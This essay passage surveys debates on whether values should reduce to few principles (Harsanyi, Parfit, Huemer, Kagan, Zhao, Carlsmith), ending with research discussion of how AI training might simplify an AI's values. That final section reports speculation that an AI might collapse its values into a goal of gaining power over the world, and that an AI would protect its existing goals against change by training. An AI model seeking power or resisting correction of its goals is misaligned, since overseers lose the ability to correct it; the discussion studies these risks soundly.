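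Utilitarians also want to add up well-being, which may differ from utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. Suppose Rosa and Karl are each indifferent between 25 more good years and an even chance of 100 more or none. We can represent this by taking the square root of the number of years, because √25 = 5 is halfway between 0 and √100 = 10. If we weight the two people equally, giving them 25 years each scores 5 + 5 = 10, and giving Rosa 100 years and Karl none also scores 10. But if every good year contains the same amount of well-being, the second outcome contains twice as much. A utilitarian who wants to use Harsanyi's theorem therefore has to argue that the numbers representing people's attitudes to risk also measure how well their lives go.

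### The repugnant conclusion

Harsanyi's group has the same members whatever happens. Derek Parfit discovered a paradox that arises when the number of people can vary. He called its conclusion repugnant: for any world full of happy people, a world full of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better, provided it contained enough of them. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, thinks we should accept this, and derives it from three premises:

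- **Benign Addition:** if we improve the life of everyone in a world and add some new people with worthwhile lives, the result is better.
- **Non-anti-egalitarianism:** if two worlds have the same population, and one has higher total well-being, higher average well-being and a more equal distribution, that one is better.
- **Transitivity:** the ranking of worlds from better to worse obeys the transitivity axiom.

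Huemer compares three worlds, using a scale on which a life at 0 is neither worth living nor worth avoiding.

| World | Who lives there | Total well-being | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | The same million at 101, and 99 million others at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | The same 100 million as in A+, all at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

A+ is better than A by Benign Addition, because the original million are each slightly happier and the newcomers have lives worth living. Z is better than A+ by Non-anti-egalitarianism. Z is therefore better than A by Transitivity. A similar argument works whenever Z has even slightly more total well-being than A. Huemer takes this to support a very simple theory, on which one world is better than another if and only if it contains more well-being in total.

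Transitivity is the only one of these premises that coherence requires, and by itself it implies nothing about how many people there should be. The other two are ethical principles about well-being. Huemer defends Benign Addition with another Pareto condition: one world is better than another if everyone who would exist in either would rationally prefer it out of self-interest. The people at level 1 would rather live in A+ than not live at all. Carlsmith notes that arguments like Harsanyi's support Non-anti-egalitarianism, since it only compares worlds with the same population.

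An agent that refuses to put Z above A can still have transitive preferences. It could rank the worlds A, Z, A+ from best to worst and reject only Benign Addition, or rank them A+, A, Z and reject only Non-anti-egalitarianism. Judging worlds by average well-being produces the first ranking. "Maximize the average" is as short as "maximize the total", so coherence doesn't even determine which simple theory to adopt.

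The average view also has an implausible consequence. If everyone were suffering terribly, adding people who suffered slightly less would improve the world. An agent could instead qualify Benign Addition so that it applies only when the new lives reach some level, say 10. One way is to subtract 10 from each person's well-being before summing. A then scores 90 million, A+ scores −800 million and Z scores −700 million. Since every world gets one number, the ranking is transitive.

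However, this agent would rather add one miserable person at −10, whose life is worth avoiding, than 99 people at level 5, because the one lowers the score by only 20 and the 99 lower it by 495. Many people would find that harder to accept than the repugnant conclusion, and Huemer argues that every theory designed to avoid his conclusion has even more counterintuitive consequences. He may be right, but to agree with him we have to decide which of these ethical judgements we are least willing to give up. A money pump can't help us decide, because none of these agents has cyclic preferences to exploit.

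Carlsmith also applies the argument to a single life, with years in place of people. It starts with a wonderful human life. The first step improves every year of that life slightly and adds a vast number of years that are barely worth living. The second spreads the well-being evenly across all the years and raises the average a little. If each step is an improvement, you should prefer becoming a very long-lived, barely contented lizard to the original life.

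*Well-Being and Time* asks whether a good life is just a string of good years, and points out that it would be if well-being were additive. Someone who thinks a good life needs high points can object to spreading well-being evenly over the years and still have transitive preferences between lives.

Huemer compares worlds only by their inhabitants' well-being, and sets aside justice, freedom, knowledge and virtue. An agent could therefore accept his argument about well-being and still have complicated values overall.

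### Do moral factors add up?

Philosophers sometimes assume additivity without stating it. James Rachels, for example, described two men who each plan to drown a young cousin. Smith drowns his cousin, while Jones finds his already unconscious under the water and leaves him to die. Rachels thought Smith behaved no worse than Jones, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting someone die.

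Kagan's *The additive fallacy* (1988) objected to this way of arguing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, Kagan thought it relied on the assumption that an act's moral status is the sum of the separate effects of its factors. Without that assumption, a factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases could still make a difference in another. The same reasoning could also support the opposite conclusion if one started with a pair in which killing seems far worse than letting die. Kagan also asked why the factors should combine by addition rather than, say, multiplication.

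Suppose the wrongness of taking someone's money is the amount you take, multiplied by 1 if she hasn't agreed and by 0 if she has. If a friend tells you to help yourself, taking $500 is no worse than taking $5. It would be a mistake to infer that the amount never matters, because it does matter when she hasn't agreed. This rule is also short, so someone can reject additivity and still have simple values.

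A defender of additivity can reply that we have listed the wrong factors. In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz says he likes cycling and likes listening to music but dislikes doing both at once. He explains that he also cares about being able to focus, and that once we count focus as a separate value, the sum matches his preferences. He gives the same treatment to a view attributed to Kant, that happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. Schwarz attributes this difference to another value, something like people getting what they deserve.

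This is often good advice. The teacher might realise that she minds misleading people who rely on her, and that she never cared about truth as such. That would explain why she is happy to bluff at cards, and it might let her replace several values with one. But Schwarz admits that additivity is compatible with any assignment of values to complete states of affairs. If nothing else works, we can treat the complete state as a single component, with no other values to add to it.

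Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, shows that we can also do this with several components. He proposes an unusual way of dividing outcomes into parts, in which the smallest parts are propositions that each rule out one complete outcome. We can apply it to the teacher's table by assigning these scores:

- −11 for not having an honest consultation
- 19 for not having a dishonest consultation
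- −3 for not having an honest game
- −6 for not bluffing

An honest consultation rules out the other three outcomes, so its total is 19 − 3 − 6 = 10. The other totals are −20, 2 and 5, as before. Brown proves that such scores exist for any finite set of two or more outcomes, so additivity in this sense does not constrain the values of complete outcomes.

It doesn't simplify them either, because the teacher now has four scores for four outcomes. Additivity makes values simpler only when there are far fewer parts than outcomes, and whether an agent's values can be divided that way depends on what it cares about.

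### The case for separability

The best argument for separability concerns people whom a choice doesn't affect. Suppose a couple are deciding whether to have a child whose well-being would be 50, and we judge the world by the average well-being of everyone who ever lives. Having the child makes the world better if the average for everyone else is 40, and worse if it is 60. The couple would therefore have to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were before deciding. That seems absurd, because their choice can't affect the Egyptians.

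Adding up a score for each life avoids this. The Egyptians contribute the same amount to both options, so they cancel out. If we also assume that everyone counts equally, the ethics of population reduces to choosing one function, g, which turns a person's level of well-being into a score:

W = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

This is a huge simplification, and the argument for it is strong, but it doesn't determine the function g. Huemer's total view uses g(w) = w, and a view that subtracts 10 from each life uses g(w) = w − 10. Another function might give extra weight to improving the worst lives. You can also agree that the Egyptians are irrelevant but reject separability among people alive today, for example because you think helping someone matters more if her neighbours are much better off than she is. The couple who consult an Egyptologist have strange values, but they are coherent because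 they rank every possible world by a single number.

The argument also doesn't extend from separate lives to the features of a situation. One of Huemer's arguments for transitivity relies on the principle that two improvements together make a better combination. If a Honda is better than a Ford, and living in California is better than living in Texas, then a Honda in California is better than a Ford in Texas. But he applies the principle only when there are no "evaluatively significant relationships" between the things being combined, so where you live must have no bearing on which car is better.

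The teacher's values don't meet that condition. When she decides whether to tell her doctor the truth about her drinking, both options take place in a consultation. Under the principle that shared features should make no difference, she would have to ignore being in a consultation, although it is her main reason for telling the truth.

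## Reasons for few principles that do not rest on money pumps

A philosopher could grant that the teacher's values are coherent and that no trader will ever exploit them, and still urge her to look for a few principles underlying them. There are several arguments for doing so, but most rely on something that not everyone believes or wants, so they give only some agents a reason to simplify.

### Simplicity as a sign of truth

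If two students hand in the same essay, word for word, they are far more likely to have worked together than to have written it independently, because collaboration would explain a match that would otherwise be almost impossible. The philosopher Elliott Sober uses this reasoning to explain why scientists often prefer one cause to several, and Zhao borrows it for ethics.

Suppose the teacher judges that ten kinds of act are wrong, such as injuring people, breaking promises, and failing to return a kindness. On a pluralistic hypothesis like Ross's, the duties are separate, so each kind of act could be wrong or permissible regardless of the others, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If these are equally likely, the chance that all ten kinds of act are wrong is 1 in 1,024.

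On a unitary hypothesis, a single feature, such as causing suffering, makes acts wrong wherever it occurs. If there are twenty candidate features, and exactly one of them implies that all ten acts are wrong, the chance of those ten verdicts is 1 in 20. The verdicts are therefore about 51 times more likely on the unitary hypothesis than on the alternative, where their chance is 1 in 1,024 (1,024 ÷ 20 = 51.2).

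By Bayes' rule, we multiply this ratio by the odds we gave the two hypotheses beforehand. Someone who initially thought them equally likely should end up about 98% confident that a single feature is responsible.

### What the odds depend on

Someone who started out thinking pluralism was a hundred times more likely should still favour it afterwards, by about two to one. Zhao thinks this helps explain who likes grand moral theories. Moral naturalists, who think moral facts are part of the natural world, tend to expect simple explanations in morality as they do elsewhere. Non-naturalists think morality is a separate domain, so they have less reason to expect it to be simple.

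The result also depends on how far we trust particular judgements. Suppose the best single feature fits only nine of the teacher's ten verdicts, and the other nineteen features fit so badly that we can ignore them. Her verdicts still have a chance of 1 in 1,024 under pluralism, however reliable she is, because random mistakes in a list of coin tosses leave it just as random. If she is right 90% of the time, her verdicts have a chance of about 1 in 516 under the unitary hypothesis (a twentieth of 0.9⁹ × 0.1), so they still favour it by about two to one. If she is right 99% of the time, that chance falls to about 1 in 2,189, and her verdicts favour pluralism by about two to one.

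Ross thought the duty to keep a promise was as evident as a mathematical axiom, and unsurprisingly he kept a long list of duties. Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, thinks many of our moral intuitions are products of bias, and he is much more willing than Ross to overrule them.

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that a pluralist would give an act such as injuring people only an even chance of being wrong. If she gave each of the ten acts a 90% chance and treated them as independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The verdicts would then be about seven times as likely under pluralism as under the unitary hypothesis. One could object that she chose 90% because she already knew the verdicts, but whoever drew up the list of twenty features knew them too.

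It is also unclear what counts as a feature. "Being an injury, a broken promise or an unreturned kindness" is a feature in a loose sense. If every possible list of the ten acts counts as a feature, there are 1,024 features instead of twenty, and the advantage of the unitary hypothesis disappears. We can exclude such lists as unnatural, but then the result depends on a view about which features are natural. Description length depends on the choice of language because of the same difficulty.

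The argument favours a few principles over many unconnected ones, but how few depends on the verdicts, and it may be more than one. Suppose no single feature fits all ten verdicts but exactly one pair of features does. Twenty features make 190 pairs, and 1 in 190 is still about five times better than 1 in 1,024.

Philosophers also disagree about whether simplicity is a sign of truth in philosophy. According to Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, Sober and Huemer both concluded that the best reasons for preferring simple theories in science do not carry over to philosophy. Bradley (2018), in *Philosophers Should Prefer Simpler Theories*, replies to Huemer that they do. Roche (2018), in *The Perils of Parsimony*, goes further than Huemer and denies that, other things being equal, the simpler of two theories is more probable.

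### Whether there has to be a moral truth

Even if the counting is right, the argument assumes there are moral facts, because it compares how probable different hypotheses about them are. Zhao calls this assumption moral realism. He uses the term broadly, to include views on which moral truths depend on our attitudes, as long as they are truths in a demanding sense. Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts, and some of them think that calling an act wrong expresses disapproval of it without describing anything.

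A simple theory can justify overruling a judgement only if the judgement was an attempt to get something right, and liking a dish is not such an attempt. If the teacher likes ten dishes, a psychologist might run the same calculation and conclude that she likes them because they are all salty. That could well be true. But if the teacher also enjoys an eleventh dish with no salt in it, the theory gives her no reason to refuse it.

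Quasi-realists agree that moral claims express attitudes, but they reply that we can still speak of moral truth, because to say "it is true that lying is wrong" is just to say that lying is wrong. A quasi-realist could therefore restate the argument without mentioning facts. She is more confident that injury, promise-breaking and ingratitude are all wrong supposing that one feature makes acts wrong than supposing that there are many separate duties, and she applies Bayes' rule to her degrees of confidence.

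Zhao has three doubts about this strategy. The first comes from Michael Smith, who pointed out that disapproval varies only in strength, which already reflects how wrong I think an act is, so nothing is left to reflect how sure I am. Nicholas Makins has suggested that being surer could mean disapproving with less ambivalence. The second doubt is that the argument also needs degrees of confidence in one moral claim on the supposition of another, and it is unclear what ambivalence on a supposition would be. Third, even if that made sense, Zhao sees no reason why degrees of ambivalence should obey the rules of probability. He concludes only that the strategy faces serious obstacles.

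The argument from truth therefore applies to agents who think their values can be correct or mistaken, don't start out strongly convinced that the correct values are complicated, and doubt their own judgements about cases. A reflective agent that regards its values simply as what it wants can accept all of the arithmetic and still have no reason to change them.

### Fitting a curve to intuitions

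A more general version of the argument compares moral theories to curves drawn through data. A scientist can draw a wiggly curve through every point in a set of measurements, but it will usually predict the next measurement worse than a smoother curve that misses a few points, because the wiggles follow errors in the data. Statisticians call this overfitting. If moral intuitions also contain errors, a theory that fits all of them is probably reproducing some of those errors.

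Beckstead (2013) defends this approach in a thesis on the importance of the far future, and insists that it is more than an analogy. On this view, intuitions are data, moral theories are hypotheses, and biases are sources of error. The more error we expect in our intuitions, the less a theory's fit with them should count, and the more we should rely on what we thought plausible beforehand. With no error, as if God had told us the answers, we could reject any theory that missed a single one, whereas we would learn nothing from an instrument that read "6" whatever we measured.

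He gives three reasons to expect a lot of error. People in the past, including philosophers, confidently accepted practices that now seem appalling. Aristotle, for example, endorsed slavery. Psychologists have found that irrelevant factors influence our judgements. And philosophers have shown that some of our firmest convictions can't all be true.

More intuitions won't necessarily help. If a compass is often wrong, but as likely to be wrong in one direction as in the other, the average of enough readings will point north. But if somebody reads that compass once and adjusts it so that it always tends towards that first reading, taking a thousand more readings won't get you any closer to north.

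This makes a large difference to the teacher's odds. Suppose she is right 80% of the time and a one-feature theory fits eight of her ten verdicts. The odds then favour pluralism by about three to one. If the theory fits eighty of a hundred verdicts, the same calculation gives odds of about twelve million to one in favour of the theory. But the calculation treats her mistakes as independent. If she formed most of the hundred verdicts under the influence of a strict grandmother, they are more like repeated readings of the second compass, and the twelve-million figure means very little.

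Beckstead concludes that a few counterexamples of the same kind aren't enough reason to reject an otherwise good theory. He argues that people who already count simplicity in a theory's favour should give it more weight once they see how unreliable intuitions are. Someone undecided between a long list of duties and the view that we should follow whichever rules have the best consequences might then lean towards the second view. Beckstead doesn't try to show that the true theory is simple. He notes that Thomas Nagel and Larry Temkin are deeply sceptical about valuing simplicity in ethics, and he leaves that question open.

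Huemer wants to sort intuitions before fitting a theory to them. He thinks we should distrust those that favour ourselves or our own culture, or that would have helped our ancestors to reproduce. Many of the remaining intuitions may still be mistaken, but agreement among them can help us find the mistakes. For example, six witnesses to a robbery might be interviewed separately about the getaway car's number plate. If two give the same number and the other four each give a different one, the two who agree are almost certainly right, even though most of the witnesses are wrong.

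He most trusts what he calls formal intuitions, which don't evaluate anything in particular. Two examples are that "better than" is transitive and that if each of two acts is wrong, doing both is wrong. Suppose one act would harm Rosa by 1 and benefit Karl by 2, and another would harm Karl by 1 and benefit Rosa by 2. Someone who thinks it wrong to harm one person to give another a slightly larger benefit may have to condemn both acts. Yet doing both leaves Rosa and Karl each better off by 1.

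Huemer thinks cases like this might eventually justify giving up the rule against harming and instead judging acts by their consequences, which would greatly simplify the theory. But he also mentions a way to keep the rule, which is to say that the second harm stops being of the forbidden kind when you also perform the first act. This would add another exception to the theory, so formal intuitions can show that a theory has to change without showing that it has to become simpler.

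In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers gives Kant's ethics as a historical example of an overfitted theory. Kant held that we must treat humanity in every person as an end and never merely as a means. He also accepted that husbands were superior to their wives, a belief that was common among people around him but fits badly with that principle. Powers describes this belief as an extra parameter that made the theory agree with bad data and then also give bad answers about women's income and public life.

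This is a good warning about exceptions, but "you may lie in games" is also an extra parameter, and most people would keep it. We can't tell which exceptions to keep by counting parameters. Powers recommends simplicity only as a tiebreaker between theories that are otherwise equally good, and points out that overfitting is hard to detect in ethics. A forecaster can check a prediction about clouds by looking at the sky, but we have no comparable way to check a theory about when to divert a runaway trolley.

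Carlsmith asks why an anti-realist should worry about overfitting. Overfitting is a mistake when we are trying to describe something real, because fitting the noise gives us a false picture of it. If there are no moral facts to describe, then a policy of doing whatever seems right in each case fits the data perfectly, and it is unclear what is wrong with it. That policy would be hard to describe briefly, but the purpose of ethics isn't to predict our own choices, and anyone who wants to know what she would choose in some case can ask herself.

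An anti-realist can still use the method to some extent, because people also make mistakes by their own standards. If the teacher marks thirty essays in an evening and is much harsher on the last ten, she will probably blame tiredness and mark them again, treating her late-night judgements as noisy evidence of her rested ones. But if she still thinks party lies and exam lies differ after a good night's sleep, the difference isn't noise. Huemer makes a related point when he says that anti-realists can't justify large revisions to common morality, because they have no independent moral truth for a bias to lead them away from.

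So curve-fitting gives every agent with unreliable judgements a reason to smooth out some of them. This smoothing leads to a few principles only if what the agent is trying to discover, whether a moral truth or its own settled preferences, is simple.

### Distinctions without a deeper reason

Kagan objects to dangling distinctions, those with no deeper explanation, and his argument doesn't depend on probabilities. He imagines a slaveholder who wonders when a gentleman must help someone who is being whipped, and who finds that a principle based on skin colour matches all his intuitions. The match plainly doesn't justify the principle. Kagan thinks that to justify it, the slaveholder would have to derive the importance of skin colour from something more general, which he can't do.

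If we apply this test to everything, we get something like a simple theory. To keep a distinction, we must explain it by a broader one, and that by a broader one still, until we reach a few that need no explanation. We must give up any distinction we can't connect to those few. Kagan uses the test to reject the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, as part of an argument that we should always bring about the best consequences.

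Zhao replies that many unexplained distinctions, such as those between friends and strangers or between ourselves and other people, don't seem arbitrary even when we notice that they are unexplained. Zhao adds that saying they must be arbitrary seems to assume the value of simplicity, which the argument was meant to support.

Most people think that someone who lets a stranger drown is callous and that someone who holds a stranger's head under water is a monster. They may also be surer of this difference than of the rule that every moral difference must have a deeper explanation. If nothing deeper explains this one, they could reasonably reject that rule.

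Lastly, explanations have to stop somewhere, as Kagan accepts. He treats the distinction between producing the most good and producing less as basic. If one basic distinction is allowed, we need a reason to think that one is better than ten, and it is hard to find any reason other than a preference for simplicity.

The example of the slaveholder gives little support to the view that values should reduce to a few principles. Carlsmith asks in a footnote whether the trouble with slaveholders was really that their values took too long to describe. "Help people of your own colour" is about as short as "help people". We object to the first because skin colour is a terrible reason for leaving someone to be whipped, and we would object just as much if it followed from a general principle.

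Kagan's test is still useful, because we find some distinctions embarrassing once we see that we can't defend them, and dropping those would make our values somewhat simpler. But a reflective agent doesn't have to apply the test to all its distinctions unless it already believes that every difference needs a deeper reason, which is itself a substantial ethical view.

### Ease of use

People also recommend simple theories because they are easier to apply. Some philosophers of science, including Bas van Fraassen, defend simplicity as a reason to use a theory, not as a reason to believe it.

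Zhao thinks convenience is the wrong kind of reason to prefer a simple theory in ethics. If someone believes we may kill one person to save five, the convenience of his theory does not support that belief. It is also unclear how much accuracy we should give up for convenience. A realist can compare simplicity and fit by asking how much each raises the chance that a theory is true, but an anti-realist cannot compare them this way and might use convenience only to break ties.

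Simple theories are often inconvenient to use. The teacher knows immediately that she mustn't raise a pupil's mark because he cried. To work this out from the principle of utility, she would have to estimate the effects on the pupil, his classmates, their future employers, and everyone's trust in exams. Utilitarians since Mill have advised people to follow familiar rules instead of deciding this way.

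Her judgement is quick, but the process behind it is complex. Zhao cites psychologists who think such judgements come from fast, unconscious processes that respond to many features at once. For example, nearly everyone thinks it wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would kill five others, and people reach this verdict easily even when they can't state the rule behind it. Philosophers have offered at least four different principles to explain it.

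Principles might be more useful in unfamiliar situations, where we have no intuitions to guide us. Carlsmith takes this argument seriously but isn't fully satisfied by it. We usually do have some intuition about an unfamiliar situation, and the question is whether to trust it. When we have none, we can often wait until the situation arises, and many of the cases philosophers invent never will. A principle that fits all our old cases may also be a bad guide to new ones.

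Simplicity is much more useful when many people have to follow the same rules. One reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that laws and social norms have to be short enough for people to remember and apply. The same reader thought these rules should otherwise match people's intuitions as closely as possible, and could match them more closely if something applied the rules for us. A school might therefore forbid teachers to change marks for personal reasons, even if every teacher there could imagine a good exception. This gives the school a reason to keep its rulebook short, but its teachers can still have complicated values.

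How much these reasons matter depends on an agent's memory, its time, and whether it has to explain itself to others. Limits on memory and computation might also lead a learning system to compress its values, whether or not it has a reason to.

### Knowing what you stand for

In *Seeing more whole*, Carlsmith (2023) suggests that anti-realists have a reason to look for general principles because these help us see what we are doing with our lives. Several of his friends have moved from total utilitarianism to the view that ethics is a mess of many values. He sympathizes but thinks this view has a drawback. A total utilitarian knows what she is working for and will admit what follows from it. Someone who just does what seems sensible each time may not know what her choices add up to, and so can't decide whether she approves.

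Imagine you are eating pork when a friend tells you about a man who keeps his dog in a crate too small to turn over in. You are horrified. Then you remember that farmers keep pigs in much the same way, and you find that you don't much mind. After examining more cases, you discover that you care about whichever animals your culture happens to care about.

That is a short and accurate description of your values, and you may dislike it intensely. You might decide to care about suffering in any animal, which would simplify your values. But Carlsmith doesn't think the discovery forces this on you, and what you do about the pork is your choice. He criticizes other anti-realists for assuming that they must give up an attitude once they know where it came from, when all our attitudes came from somewhere.

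Self-knowledge can also count against a simple theory. A slave owner who declares that he treats all men as equals has a simple but false account of his values. Carlsmith warns against simplifying or distorting yourself to make yourself easier to see. If your values are complicated, an accurate picture of them will be complicated too. By his argument, people who want to understand themselves have a reason to look for patterns, but he adds that self-understanding has to compete with other aims, such as going for a jog.

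### A taste for system

Finally, someone may just like having few principles. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett defended his search for general principles without relying on moral realism, tracing it to a wish to be "whole and interconnected in my person". This wish is hard to argue with, but it gives no reason to anyone who doesn't share it. Zhao suspects that most people would rather keep their judgements about cases than have few principles.

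He also thinks it is a bad basis for judging others. If everyone else in a group wants to go to the park, I would be overbearing to insist on a film. It would be much worse to blame people for refusing to kill one person to save five when my only reason was that I like tidy theories. This objection doesn't apply to someone who simplifies only her own aims, such as a teacher who decides to spend all her free time on music.

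Carlsmith points out that even a sincere preference for system is only one preference among others. Logical consistency doesn't depend on a preference, since you can't both buy an expensive suit and not buy it, however little you care about being consistent. But you can have a long list of values, and a wish to shorten it has to be weighed against everything on it.

For example, the teacher could simplify her values by resolving always to tell the truth. This would change nothing in her consultations, where she is already honest, but she would lose 3 units of utility in every card game where she would have bluffed. Suppose that utilities for separate evenings add up, and that having one rule about honesty is worth 100 units a year to her. She should adopt the rule if she would have bluffed in thirty games a year, because she would lose only 90 units, but she should keep the exception if she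 would have bluffed in forty, because she would lose 120.

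## Why a reasoning system might simplify its values anyway

Values can become simpler by choice, as when a teacher resolves always to tell the truth, or as a side effect of how a mind learns or saves effort. Writers on AI take the second possibility seriously because the usual ways of training AI systems favour simple solutions.

### What training keeps and what it shortens

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers train a network by showing it examples or rewarding its successes, and a procedure called gradient descent makes small changes to the weights that would have improved the result. *Value systematization* describes a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, and Ngo looks for the source of each in training.

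Conservatism comes partly from the small steps of training, which change the network's representation of a value only slowly. A network also works in layers, each using the output of the one before. Training can have more trouble changing the early layers than the late ones, so values stored in early layers might last. Developers may also want to slow such changes, since a system whose core values kept shifting would be unreliable.

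Trained networks tend to settle on simple solutions when several would fit the examples. Developers often strengthen this tendency with weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, so that weights that don't help fade away. This may explain grokking, in which a network keeps training after it has stopped improving on its training examples and becomes much better at cases it has never seen. Ngo's shortest summary of his idea is "grokking values". He adds that if developers rewarded a system for accurately describing its intentions before it acted, intentions it could state and justify quickly would have an advantage.

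Suppose an AI has come to value satisfying its curiosity, getting access to more tools and stockpiling resources, because these helped it during training. Ngo fears that it might replace these values with the single goal of gaining power over the world. An AI that began by valuing obedience and human morality might instead end up wanting to do what people would want in some idealized setting.

Training can also simplify an AI's values by dropping one instead of finding a principle that covers them all. Suppose one principle covers nine of an AI's ten values. The tenth then takes up a disproportionate share of the space needed to represent all ten, and training may drop it without the AI having learned anything more about that value.

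Ngo accepts that all this is very speculative. He expects early human-level AI systems to be more conservative than people, because networks have much more capacity and data than brains and so have less need to simplify. He also questions how much simpler the whole system would become, since someone with one very general value may need an elaborate picture of the world to act on it. This doubt seems important because weight decay acts on the whole network, so it favors simplifying the part that represents values no more than the part that handles French grammar.

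### From compressed knowledge to simple goals

In 2024 Ngo wrote out a bolder argument, which he presented as an attempt to make sense of Yudkowsky's views and did not claim to endorse. It goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence is largely the ability to find patterns, and a mind that has found a pattern can store it in place of many details. As AI systems become more intelligent, they will therefore compress what they represent more and more.
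2. The simplest goals are those that an agent can evaluate by scoring many small parts separately and adding the scores, with no narrow limit on where they apply. A goal about "this room" needs a definition of a room, with all its awkward cases.
3. So the goals of very intelligent systems will tend towards filling the universe with copies of some small pattern that means nothing to us.

He compares this with how utilitarians define welfare. A list of everything that makes life good preserves most of our values but is long to specify. "Satisfied preferences" is shorter, but under that definition pointless preferences count like any others. "Pleasure" is shorter still, and its most extreme supporters would fill the universe with whatever arrangement of matter produces the most of it.

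Yudkowsky didn't accept the emphasis on compression. He replied that nothing important in his argument depended on the patterns being small or simple, and that he wouldn't be shocked if an AI's goals turned out far more complicated than ours.

Ngo then raised several objections to his own argument, including that compressed knowledge is slow to use. In principle all of chemistry follows from physics, but a chemist who had to derive it every time would get very little done. Ngo imagines a park ranger who learns about evolution. She could now forget some facts about her animals and work them out again later, but she keeps them because they are useful to have at hand. Evolution gives her a structure for organizing them. Ngo therefore replaced compression with "systematicity", which is roughly how far a mind could rederive its detailed representations from a few simple, high-level ones.

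If the schoolteacher's values became systematic in this sense, she might see honesty, loyalty and kindness as ways of serving people's welfare and still keep every rule she had. Her values would take slightly longer to describe than before. She would act differently only when a rule conflicted with the principle, because she would now follow the principle.

Another objection is that goals needn't compress just because beliefs do. A simple theory that fits past observations often predicts new ones, which gives a mind a reason to prefer it, but no observation shows that a goal was wrong. Ngo answers that valuing something is much like believing it would be good, so the two are hard to separate. He also thinks an agent pursuing its goals hard will keep running into cases its concepts don't cover, and that if it decides them arbitrarily, its concepts will become much more complex.

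An agent does need some way to settle new cases, but it needn't be a principle. The teacher can tell that a remark is cruel even if she has never heard it before and couldn't say what it has in common with other cruel remarks. What she learned from earlier cases carries over to this one, so she doesn't have to add it to a list.

### A shorter description of the same goal

One of Ngo's readers objected that the argument conflates two meanings of "simpler". Suppose an AI that lacks the concept of an even number has to choose a number from 1 to 10, and wants it to be 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Once it learns the concept, it can represent its goal in fewer bits, but the goal itself hasn't changed, because the AI will still choose from the same five numbers.

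An agent that accepts the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 could shorten that list to "even." The two descriptions agree as long as the numbers stop at 10. If somebody later adds 12, an agent that kept the list will refuse it, while an agent that kept only the word "even" will accept it. Compression can therefore change what an agent does in new situations even if it changed nothing in the old ones.

Ngo's own reply was that some goals don't survive translation into better concepts. Someone who thought the earth was flat might have wanted to reach its edge. To preserve that goal today, he would need a very long description of an imaginary world with different physics and a conspiracy to fake the photographs from space. He would more naturally settle for going into space or to one of the poles. Someone who valued air would face a milder version of this problem on learning that it is about 78% nitrogen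 and 21% oxygen, because he would have to decide how far the proportions could vary. Ngo expects many old goals to merge in this process, because several of them will have the same simple replacement.

This is a good reason to expect values to change when the concepts behind them break down. How much the values merge depends on how many of those concepts break down. Most of the teacher's concepts, such as a promise or a friend, have remained usable despite many scientific advances.

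### Using a principle without caring about it

An agent that finds a single goal unifying all its values can still treat that goal as a tool, as Thane Ruthenis argued in the discussion of *Value systematization*. Suppose an agent cares about two people, Alice and Bob, and has to plan at the scale of whole countries. Aiming for a healthy economy may be useful because it helps them both, and the agent can do this while occasionally checking that Alice and Bob are all right. Ruthenis thinks people drift into caring about the economy for its own sake because they lose track of which aim was serving which, and that an ideal agent wouldn't. He also remarked that having no values at all would be simplest, and that a preference for simplicity would have to be strong enough to overpower the values it replaced.

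Ngo replied that the original values are often too vague to go back to. Suppose you want one particular gear in a machine to keep turning, and the machine repairs itself by replacing the gear's atoms. After a while it is unclear which gear you meant, but "the gear that moves the piston" still identifies one. Ruthenis saw this as finding out what you had valued all along. Either way, the value becomes clearer, but the number of values doesn't change.

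The objection Ngo found most compelling is that agents will protect the goals they already have. An AI that cares about a hundred things would see coming to care about only one of them as a disaster for the other ninety-nine. It might even accept being less capable to prevent this, and greater intelligence wouldn't remove its reason for doing so. But an agent can protect its goals only if it can detect and influence changes to them, which a system may be unable to do during training.

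Training may also do little to preserve a goal that hardly affects behaviour. Suppose an AI behaves well only because this serves some distant goal of its own. Ngo suggested in 2024 that training could then reduce that goal to something very simple, since the good behaviour would stay the same. A year earlier he had pointed out that training might instead remove the goal and leave the AI valuing the good behaviour for its own sake. Both outcomes could be simpler than the starting point, so we can't predict which to expect from a preference for simplicity alone.

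Ngo's more recent work gives independent parts a larger role. In a 2025 talk, whose slides he published in February 2026, he contrasted centralized agents, which expected utility theory describes, with distributed agents, whose parts have more autonomy. He thinks centralized agents are more efficient and distributed agents cope better with situations that nobody predicted, though he admits he can't yet properly define the second strength. He wants to understand how an agent could have both.

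In the later discussion, he explained that the parts of a distributed agent can cooperate through shared values such as honesty even if they ultimately want different things. His example was a small town where people sell goods from an unattended stall with a box for the money. On this view, honesty is worth keeping as a firm commitment, whereas the convert to utilitarianism in his earlier essay began lying whenever it was useful. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written on decision theory, replied that self-interest was enough to explain the stall, because nobody in a small town wants to be seen stealing.

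### Why people simplify their morality

Wei Dai has also asked why people simplify their moral values at all, when they could just go with whichever value feels stronger at the time. He offered several possible reasons in a comment on *Value systematization*:

- People want to reason explicitly about their values, and they can only do this with definitions short enough to handle in words.
- Moral philosophers compete for status, and their colleagues judge a theory by how simple it is and how many intuitions it fits.
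- In everyday life, people compete to show that they hold approved values, which is easier if the values are easy to state.
- A taste for simplicity has served us very well in understanding the world, and we carry it over to values, where it may not belong.

In a much older essay he described how this last habit might work. If most of your guesses about which of two shapes is bigger agree with the mathematical concept of area, and a few don't, you will sensibly conclude that those few were mistakes. He suggested that people do the same with moral intuitions, finding a principle that fits most of them and treating the rest as errors. Accepting a principle also weakens the intuitions that conflict with it, so two people who start with the same intuitions could become a utilitarian and an egoist just because they heard of different theories first.

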